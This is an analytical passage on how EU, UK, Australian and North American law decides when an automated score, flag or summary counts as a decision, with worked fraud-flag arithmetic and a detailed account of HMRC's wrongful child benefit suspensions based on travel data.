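Summaries need a closer look because the exemption relies heavily on what the reader does. The UK Home Office has tested a tool that uses AI to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims, which makes it a realistic case for testing the Commission's reasoning. The comparison is only an analogy, because the tool is governed by UK law rather than the AI Act, and because the draft's examples of summaries concern benefits, while help with examining asylum applications comes under a separate point of Annex III.

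The European Commission exempts the summary of a conversation insofar as the case handler took part in the conversation and can check the summary, so that the output supports the decision rather than determining it. An asylum official who conducted the interview could notice that the summary had left something out. An official who inherits the case from a colleague has no memory of the interview and would have to rely on the transcript, as in the Commission's example of medical reports, where the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding.

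Reading the transcript takes up the time that the tool is supposed to save. In the Home Office's own evaluation of its pilot, published in 2025, the summaries saved officials about 23 minutes per case. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Officials may have saved time because good summaries with references helped them find the right passage faster, or because they read less of the transcript. If they read less, that weakens the safeguard on which the exemption depends.

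In an invented case, a woman says in her interview that armed men came to her house twice and that she fled after the second visit. The software's summary of the interview mentions only one visit. An official compares the summary with her written statement, which mentions two, sees a contradiction and begins to doubt her account. The software recommended nothing, but its omission affected the substance of the decision.

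In the Commission's example of a visa office, software that scans and files visa documents can be exempt provided that it doesn't filter out or hide documents, label them as more or less useful, suggest next steps or assess credibility. The Commission also has an exemption for summaries, but it doesn't explain how this fits with those conditions. A summary leaves material out, and choosing what to keep resembles judging what is useful. The exemption and the conditions are consistent only if the official can consult the original documents and actually does.

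An assessor of such a tool should therefore ask who conducted the interview, how often officials open the transcript, whether each statement in the summary links to its source passage, and whether the tool flags inconsistencies. A tool that lists contradictions in a person's account has begun to evaluate the case, and if it assesses the person's reliability, it may also be profiling them.

### When providers judge their own systems

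A provider can rely on an exemption without approval from any authority. The provider writes an assessment that describes the system's intended purpose, explains why Annex III covers it, states which condition for exemption applies and why, and explains why the system does not profile anyone. Once the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has the duties that come with a high-risk system. An obvious objection to letting providers make this assessment is that they have a commercial interest in finding their systems exempt.

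The European Commission cites several safeguards. Providers must finish the assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and must show it to national authorities on request. They must also register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages deployers to check before buying. Authorities can reclassify a system, order the provider to correct it, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to get around the rules.

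The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the requirement to register exempt systems, which it describes as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduces the information providers have to enter. They no longer have to summarise the grounds for considering the system not high-risk or list the member states where it is available, both of which were required by the original wording, as it appears in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

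The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and status, its intended purpose, and the condition on which the provider relies. For a high-risk system, the provider also has to describe the data the system uses and its operating logic. Anyone searching the database for exempt systems will see that a company claims the "preparatory task" condition, but not why it thinks the condition applies or in which countries it sells the product. The company will still have its reasons on file. An equality body that needs them for its work may be able to get them through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but these provisions give a claimant no such right.

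Article 80 requires an authority to evaluate an exempt system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk (activeMind.legal, *Article 80*). The authority then applies the conditions of Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so the final guidelines matter in practice even though they aren't binding. If it finds the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to comply. A provider that fails to do so faces fines and provisional measures (European Commission, *Article 80*).

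These are serious powers, but authorities need a reason to use them. The person affected by a flag often doesn't know it exists, and the public database no longer has to contain the provider's argument. Authorities can run their own checks, so the safeguards could work well where an authority has the staff and is willing to do this, but they offer much less protection where it waits for complaints.

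The gap is wider for a provider who concludes that its system is not in Annex III. That provider doesn't have to write the assessment or register anything, so it has an incentive to call a tool "case allocation" instead of claiming an exemption for it. In at least one such case, the Commission requires the provider to demonstrate its claim to the authority, when a company says its credit-scoring tool is only for non-essential services, such as holiday loans.

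### When the actual use differs from the intended one

A classification based on purpose can also go wrong after an honest assessment if the buyer uses the system for something other than the purpose the provider wrote down. A benefits agency might buy a tool to assign files by workload, notice that the files it identifies as complicated often contain errors, and start investigating those claimants first.

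According to the European Commission, a provider can't just choose a convenient description of its system, because its sales materials and the foreseeable uses of a broadly marketed product also count. The Commission also says that a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The agency in the example would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems itself. The original vendor would have to give the agency the documentation and technical access it needed to do so, unless the vendor had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The European Union kept this exception when it rewrote this part of the Act in 2026.

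That covers a deliberate change of purpose fairly well, but it works less well when officials' habits change and the stated purpose stays the same. Officials who once checked every summary against the transcript may check one in ten after a busy year, even though the tool's purpose and the vendor's instruction to review the source haven't changed. The European Commission makes the exemption for summaries depend on that review, but it doesn't say who has to notice when the review stops, or whether stopping amounts to a change of purpose. An assessor should therefore treat the provider's classification as a description of the tool's design and collect separate evidence of how the office uses it, such as how often officials open the underlying documents.

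### When the duties start

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

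In practice, the registration duty probably starts in December 2027. The amending law did not postpone the section of the Act that contains the duty, but a provider registers a system because it relies on Article 6(3), which does not apply until then.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring product before the deadline, it can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the amending law replaced it with the date the high-risk rules begin to apply.

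High-risk systems intended for public authorities must meet the AI Act's requirements by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design doesn't change. If a benefits agency already uses a system to flag applications for fraud checks, the requirements might not apply to that system until then, unless the agency makes a significant change to it sooner.

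## How data protection law, courts and other countries define a decision

Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, data protection law and many rules outside the EU tie their duties to a decision, but courts and legislators disagree about what counts as one. Some consider how much the outcome depends on the machine, and others consider what the human reviewer does. One Australian court asked whether an official had mentally reached a conclusion. The same software can therefore be covered by one country's rules but not another's.

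### The conditions in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". An organisation that can show that any one of these is not met does not have to comply with the article, but the GDPR's general duties still apply.

The GDPR doesn't define a decision. Recital 71, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the GDPR's article on automated decisions, says that a decision "may include a measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. "Measure" is broad enough that it could plausibly cover a suspended payment or a restricted account, even though neither is a final decision on the person's case.

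The word "solely" gives organisations their simplest defence, since they can put a member of staff at the end of the process. European data protection authorities tried to limit this defence in guidelines they finalised in 2018, which call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. A Dutch appeal court later took a similar view in cases brought by Uber drivers.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for example when an agency withdraws a benefit. A similarly significant effect has no fixed threshold. A bank's ten-minute hold on a payment would hardly qualify, but a week-long hold might if it made the customer lose the flat she was paying a deposit on.

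If all the conditions hold, the organisation may make the decision this way only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law that includes safeguards authorises it. Recital 71 lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the things such a law may authorise. A fraud score can therefore fall under Article 22 and still be legal, in which case the person mainly gains an explanation and a way to challenge the result.

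### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks and other businesses with credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

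The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The Court of Justice answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

The court found that a calculated probability that someone will repay can count as a decision, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects.

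The judges discussed "solely" only briefly. They treated the condition as satisfied because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the German court's question described it as automated. Once the score is the decision, only the processing that produced it counts, so a bank's loan officer who reads the score afterwards doesn't make the decision less automated.

The analysis then depends mostly on the score's effect. The German court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. Paragraph 48 of the judgment gives the factual basis for that phrase, citing the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice concluded that such a score affects the person at least significantly.

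The court supported this reading by pointing to the gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If the score were only a preparatory act and the bank alone made the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could demand one from the bank if its refusal counted as automated, but the bank generally wouldn't have the information. The court thought this would let businesses circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

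SCHUFA may have been accurate in saying that its partners made the decisions, as the Home Office may have been in describing its visa tool. SCHUFA's defence failed because the court looked at what the score led to. The useful evidence for assessing a flag is therefore the share of flagged people who end up with the bad outcome, which an organisation can usually calculate from its own records.

### What the ruling leaves open

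The judges accepted "almost all cases" as enough but did not say whether eight in ten, or six in ten, would be. They also described the score's role in two slightly different ways. In the reasoning, the score "plays a determining role", while the final ruling requires only that the lender draws strongly on it. A bank that weighs a score heavily alongside income and savings, but still lends to half of those with low scores, might meet the second description but not the first.

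As with ACC's suspension figures, a high refusal rate does not prove that the score caused the refusals. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had also found that the score normally determined whether and how the lender would contract with someone. Without such a finding, a high refusal rate is good evidence that an organisation relied on the score, but the organisation can contest it.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to scores that an organisation produces for itself. The court tied its concern about a gap in legal protection to situations with "three stakeholders", meaning the person, the scoring company and the lender. A bank that builds its own model has the information and can explain it, so that concern mostly does not apply. The argument that the word "decision" has a broad meaning still applies, because it does not depend on who owns the software.

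Flags that lead to an investigation are a harder case still. The ruling concerns the use of a score to start, carry out or end a contract. The canteen cook's fraud score led to a demand for bank statements, and most people who receive such a demand may well get their money eventually. She could argue that the demand is a significant measure and that it follows from the score every time. That argument would be strong if the agency suspended payments to everyone it flagged, but weaker if it only asked for a document and kept paying.

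The court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law on scoring validly authorised what SCHUFA did. If it didn't, SCHUFA had no legal basis for the scores and was breaching the prohibition.

In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled on what explanation people can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims the material is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. SCHUFA's original reply to OQ would probably not meet the court's standard for an explanation.

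In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in a package of amendments to digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar complaint. Member states also seem to have been unconvinced, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text left out the change. The AI half of the package moved ahead separately. It reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and became the law that postponed the high-risk rules. The data protection half does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the existing wording of Article 22 still applies.

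### The Australian letter that nobody decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official named Celantano took on the request, spoke to both men, and entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The software produced a letter with a Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom, and it went out on 8 December 2014 without Celantano having read it.

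In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which it described as a payout figure that included interest. This was about A$318,000 less than the original bill. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had never made a decision about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it.

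In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held by two to one that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. All the judges thought the natural reading of the tax office's letter was that Pintarich's payment would clear his whole debt. But Celantano, the tax officer, had agreed only to a payment date. He had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority, so the majority found that nobody had made the decision the letter expressed, and Pintarich lost. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair.

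Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should examine whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was handling a case assigned to him and had the legal power to grant the request. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without reading. An agency could not disown that letter, he reasoned, so it should not be able to disown this one on the ground that the text differed from what the official had in mind.

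Kerr worried more about automation. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", because departments already used software to make decisions in bulk without a person considering each one. The majority had expected cases like Pintarich's to be rare, but Kerr doubted they would be.

Article 22 applies stricter rules when the human is removed from a system, but under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, removing the human can mean that there is no decision, and so perhaps nothing for a court to review. Parliament can avoid this by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as it did in a 2011 law on business names that Kerr cited. The majority also conceded that a mental process may not be necessary in every context, so the ruling is weaker authority than its reputation among critics of automation might suggest.

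Kerr's approach would help people like Pintarich, who receive an official-looking letter, but it would do little for someone with a flag on her file. People outside the office never see the flag, so they can't mistake it for a decision. Only a test based on consequences, like the one in SCHUFA, covers an output that stays inside the office.

Australia has since changed its privacy law, but not the *Pintarich* test. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of software to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty extends to software that does something "substantially and directly related to making" such a decision, which could include producing a score that an official relies on. But it requires only a general statement in the policy, and gives the person whom the software flagged no notice or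 new right of appeal.

### Human involvement in the UK, California and Colorado

The human reviewer gets more attention in three newer laws than in Article 22. In the UK and California, a system falls outside the main duties if its human reviewer is good enough. In Colorado, human review is mostly something a person can request afterwards.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify. It also drops the general prohibition on such decisions except where sensitive data,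 such as health records, are involved. For other data, an organisation may automate significant decisions if it tells people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

The reference to profiling helps people whom a system has scored, because it stops an organisation from pointing to a reviewer and ignoring the score. It is unclear whether a UK court would go as far as SCHUFA. The ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British judges, although they may take it into account. The Act refers to human involvement in taking "the decision" without saying which step that is, so a claimant could still argue that the score was the decision and that no human was involved in it.

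California's rules on automated decision-making technology were issued under the state's consumer privacy act, and their main duties start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, that the rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A system is therefore still covered if its reviewer has that authority but looks only at the score.

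California also imposes heavier duties when a system is covered. A business must notify people before using the system and, with some exceptions, either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human. But the rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and they don't cover public benefits.

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the new act is titled, covers systems that "materially influence" a consequential decision. A system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome,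 "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise changing how someone makes it.

That list describes the systems that decision-focused rules tend to miss, and the act still covers them when a human is involved at the end of the process. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review" of it. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the outcome, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The deployer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the attorney general can enforce the requirement.

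CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's. That is true of the definition, but the act's exclusions narrow its scope considerably. The act excludes administrative routing and customer service triage if they don't materially influence someone's access to a service. It also excludes activities relating to technologies for fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, without that condition. The act therefore probably wouldn't cover a fraud flag on a benefit claim, however much the flag influenced the result, whereas the European Commission's draft treats such a flag as high-risk.

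Colorado has not yet settled how influence will be proved, because its attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's response, describes a presumption in the interim draft of 6 October. An output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". A business can rebut this with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

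Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for her own reasons. This is logically correct, but the business has the case notes, the timings and the reviewer's instructions, and the customer has none of them. It is therefore easier for the business to show that its reviewer worked independently than for the customer to show the opposite. The draft also lets businesses rebut the presumption with consistently applied hard cut-offs. This is harder to defend, since a person may well have chosen the cut-off, but everyone below it still gets the same result because of the software's score.

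### Rules for governments' own systems

Canada and the US federal government use broader tests, but only for public bodies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It applies when a federal department uses such a system to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. Because the definition includes systems that only assist, a department cannot avoid the directive by arguing that an official makes the final decision. Because the directive includes related assessments, it also covers scores and risk categories that precede a decision.

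The department must complete an impact assessment before it uses the system, and the result places the system at one of four levels. The department may let the system decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, because the rules themselves require one for some of the systems they cover.

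In the US, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. It applies whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, continue to monitor them, train their operators and, where appropriate, give people a chance to appeal.

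"Principal basis" is a stricter test than "assists". If an official weighs a fraud score with five other documents, the Canadian directive clearly applies, while an American agency could argue that the score was not the principal basis. But the memo also refers to "actions", which could include a suspension or an investigation that the agency would not call a decision.

### One bank score under seven tests

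In an invented example, a bank's own software gives every outgoing payment a fraud score. Out of 100,000 payments, it releases 97,000 at once and holds 3,000 for analysts, who block 2,700 and release 300. One of the blocked payments is a customer's deposit on a second-hand van, and the seller is genuine.

The table shows how the tests would probably apply, first to the bank and then to a public agency that used the same process on benefit payments. In each row, the agency belongs to the country or state concerned.

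| Test | The bank | A public agency | Words that make the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | Arguably covered | Arguably covered, though a law may authorise it | "solely"; "draws strongly" |
| Australia, *Pintarich* majority | Not relevant, as the case concerns official powers | The score is not a decision; the analyst's block is | "mental process" |
| UK, 2025 Act | Covered if the analysts add little | Same as the bank | "meaningful human involvement" |
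| California | Probably outside | Outside, as only businesses are covered | "substantially replace" |
| Colorado | Probably outside | Probably outside | "fraud prevention" |
| Canada, federal directive | Outside, as a private company | Covered | "assists or replaces" |
| US, M-25-21 | Outside, as a private company | Probably covered | "principal basis" |

The EU result depends on how one reads the nine-in-ten figure. It is close to the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA ruling, and no customer loses a payment without a bad score, because the analysts can only block payments that the software has held. But the bank made the score itself, and its analysts may have investigated every payment properly. The customer would have a stronger case if the bank bought its scores from an outside company that, like SCHUFA, controlled its own data and methods.

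The hold may also count as a decision, separately from the block. The software imposes it without any human involvement, so it meets the "solely" requirement, and the remaining question is whether it affects the customer significantly. If analysts clear the queue within the hour, it probably doesn't. The customer has a much better case if the bank has no analysts on duty from Friday evening to Monday morning and the van goes to another buyer in the meantime. Few organisations would think to check their weekend staffing when looking for automated decisions.

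In the UK and California, the percentages are of little help, because an analyst could block nine cases in ten either by carefully reviewing an excellent score or by clicking "block" on a mediocre one unless something looks odd. An assessor would need to know what the analysts see, how long they take and why they released the 300. California's privacy act also exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That exemption probably takes most of a bank's customer data out of the rules, even if its analysts contribute nothing useful.

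In Colorado, an exclusion for fraud prevention could outweigh a broad definition of a decision. The first draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), counted "transmitting or exchanging funds" as a financial service and used the closure of a checking account as an example of a decision that a business must explain. A blocked payment would fit that definition, and under the interim draft's presumption the bank would have to show that the score hadn't influenced the 2,700 blocks. But the bank would have no such duty if the fraud exclusion applied, and its lawyers would rely on the plain words "technologies used for fraud prevention". The customer's best reply is that the clause ends with a reference to controls "required under state or federal law", which might limit the exclusion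 to legally required checks. That reading is possible, but the broader one seems more natural. If the bank used the same software to set overdraft limits, the exclusion would no longer help it, and the customer could ask for an explanation of her score and a review of the outcome.

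## Counting the harm from welfare fraud flags

Suppose a benefits agency runs 100,000 claims through a fraud tool, and 2% of the claims are fraudulent. The tool catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. Only about 25% of the 6,500 flagged claims are fraudulent, even though the tool sorts almost 95% of all claims correctly.

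Precision is this low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of honest claims produces more flags than catching most of the fraudulent ones. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same tool would produce 8,000 right flags and 4,500 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. A buyer who is told only the 80% detection rate and the 5% false positive rate therefore can't work out how many honest people the tool will flag for each fraudster it catches. At 2% fraud, at least half of the flags would be right only if the tool wrongly flagged no more than about 1.6% of honest claims.

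The harm from the 4,900 wrong flags depends on what the agency does after each one. If it asks for one document and keeps paying, each person might lose an hour or two. If it stops a payment of £100 a week for six weeks while it checks, it withholds about £2.9 million from people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will miss their rent before it pays them back. If it also ends the claim of anyone who doesn't reply in time, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged people misses the deadline, 490 people lose a benefit they are entitled to.

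The last policy would also make the agency's flags look more accurate. If the agency counted every claim it ended as a correct flag, it would report a precision of 32% instead of 25%. Anyone who receives such a figure should ask how many of the "correct" flags were confirmed by evidence and how many were counted only because the claimant didn't answer a letter.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

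HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. It decided to use the Home Office's travel records to find families who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed.

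This was data matching without machine learning. Software compared a list of claimants with air passenger records and picked out anyone who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. After removing a few cases for reasons such as a claimant's death, it had 4,183 matches to investigate. Experienced staff looked each person up in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax, and dropped 527 who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries on the other 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible.

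The pilot is a real example of the arithmetic above. The match flagged 1,938 people who turned out to be eligible or whom the PAYE check cleared. They were only about 1% of the eligible people in the sample but 46% of the matches, because few claimants had moved abroad. Even after the PAYE check, nearly four in ten of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were entitled to the money. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success and took the 61% who were not entitled as support for suspending payments immediately.

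Three things changed when the full rollout began in August 2025:

- HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with 73 questions. The pilot's form had 14 questions.
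- The travel data covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

Operational staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks. A cross-government board had approved the wider use of the travel data, but its remit covered data sharing, not what HMRC did to claimants afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and the rules did not require it to.

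By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The passenger records showed only that people intended to travel, so those who cancelled at the last minute appeared to have left. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, by The Detail, the Northern Irish outlet that investigated the scheme with the Guardian, mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or train, which the data didn't cover. Some enquiries concerned children born after the supposed absence.

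Northern Ireland had the worst results. People there often fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin and cross the land border, where the Home Office collects no passenger data. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there and found 744 eligible, so nine in ten of these flags were wrong. The pilot gave little warning of this problem. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. A pilot can reliably measure the error rate for a whole country without revealing that the tool hardly works for one group.

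Before the rollout, HMRC predicted that eligible claimants would face a "small additional administrational burden". It asked them for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from their doctor, while their payments were stopped. At 2026-27 rates, child benefit for two children is about £45 a week, so a family with two children would be about £360 short after eight weeks. HMRC cannot say how long families waited on average. The National Audit Office found that HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no direct measure of claimants' experience.

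HMRC's available indicators of harm conflicted. Complaints about child benefit did not rise, but calls from claimants under investigation rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 four weeks later. HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, but new enquiries still peaked at 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it cited the small number of complaints and payments as a sign of how claimants had fared. Those numbers are weak evidence of low harm, because a parent who has just gathered school letters and bank statements to get her benefit back may not want to start another process to claim compensation.

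HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually and decided each case on the evidence. But those staff were acting on a match that the Home Office had told HMRC could not establish residency on its own. They also no longer had the PAYE check to compare it with.

HMRC cleared 5,327 people when it restored a simplified PAYE check in late October. Running that check first would have avoided just over a third of the wrongful suspensions. Almost 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments, because the larger problem was HMRC's policy of suspending payments before asking questions, which it had also used on fewer people in the pilot.

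HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, apologised, and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. It began a second rollout in March 2026, at first with 50 new cases a week. Claimants now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. They have to send two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC again checks PAYE records at the start, uses travel data that includes ferries and trains, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

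HMRC's chief executive reported the second rollout's first results in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650 of them. Almost half of the claimants in the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes people whom the late PAYE check cleared, and HMRC now removes such people before opening an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's figure is about 51%, so the flags HMRC now acts on do not yet seem more accurate. The share found ineligible in the second rollout may rise, since ineligible cases took longer to close in the first. The clearer improvement is that a wrong flag no longer stops payments immediately.

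### Why the published counts of wrongful suspensions disagree

News reports, ministers and auditors have given very different numbers for the same 23,794 cases. The earliest were small because they counted only payments that HMRC had already restarted, so they are a poor guide to how many corrections it would eventually have to make. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, a copy of a ministerial answer, gives 589 at 28 October 2025, and Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported more than 3,600 in November.

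Later counts divided all the cases into eligible, ineligible and open. The first count below comes from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer. The March 2026 count comes from an earlier letter by Marks, which Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises.

| Date of count | Eligible or reinstated | Ineligible | Open | Source |
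|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 | Tomlinson |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 | Dunton |
| 13 March 2026 (letter) | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 | Beyond the Vote |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | about 100 | Marks |

The number of eligible people appears to fall by more than 3,000 between December and March because HMRC corrected its earlier totals, without changing its decision on anyone's eligibility. Those totals had included people whom staff had assessed but never opened an enquiry on. The corrected totals are 10,800 for November and 12,800 for December. The widely reported figure of 71% wrongly suspended is out of date because it came from the original December count.

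The National Audit Office's April count of ineligible cases was about 500 lower than HMRC's. The auditors treated 507 cases as unresolved because claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider them, while HMRC seems to have counted them as ineligible. Adding those cases to the auditors' count makes the two figures agree.

On the latest figures, about 14,400 of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible, roughly 61% of the total. The pilot's best-known figure, 61% *ineligible*, is not directly comparable because it leaves out the people cleared by the PAYE check. If the pilot is counted the same way as the rollout, 54% of its matches were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout at the time of the audit.

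Neither column perfectly records who was entitled to the money. Some people whom HMRC cleared by phone, without documents, may have been ineligible. The auditors thought this easier route probably lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC gives it as the main reason the rollout found fewer ineligible people than the pilot.

The ineligible column has a similar problem. It rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, as HMRC closed cases that had been waiting for a reply. In January Marks told MPs that HMRC treated people who had not responded to letters or calls as having left the country, as Dunton reported. Most of them may well have left, since a family that has moved to Spain has little reason to answer, but a parent who had moved within the UK or given up on 73 questions might also not reply. HMRC has since reversed some of these findings, and claimants in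 the pilot overturned about 14% of such findings on appeal, according to The Detail.

A parent can also be ineligible without having committed fraud. HMRC says most fraud and error in child benefit happens because people haven't told it about a change in their circumstances, and these counts don't distinguish parents who forgot from those who lied.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded the money back. Families fell into serious debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children. A risk model was involved, but there is good evidence that it played a smaller part than the law and the officials who applied it. Writers on AI nonetheless often cite the case as an example of harm caused by an algorithm.

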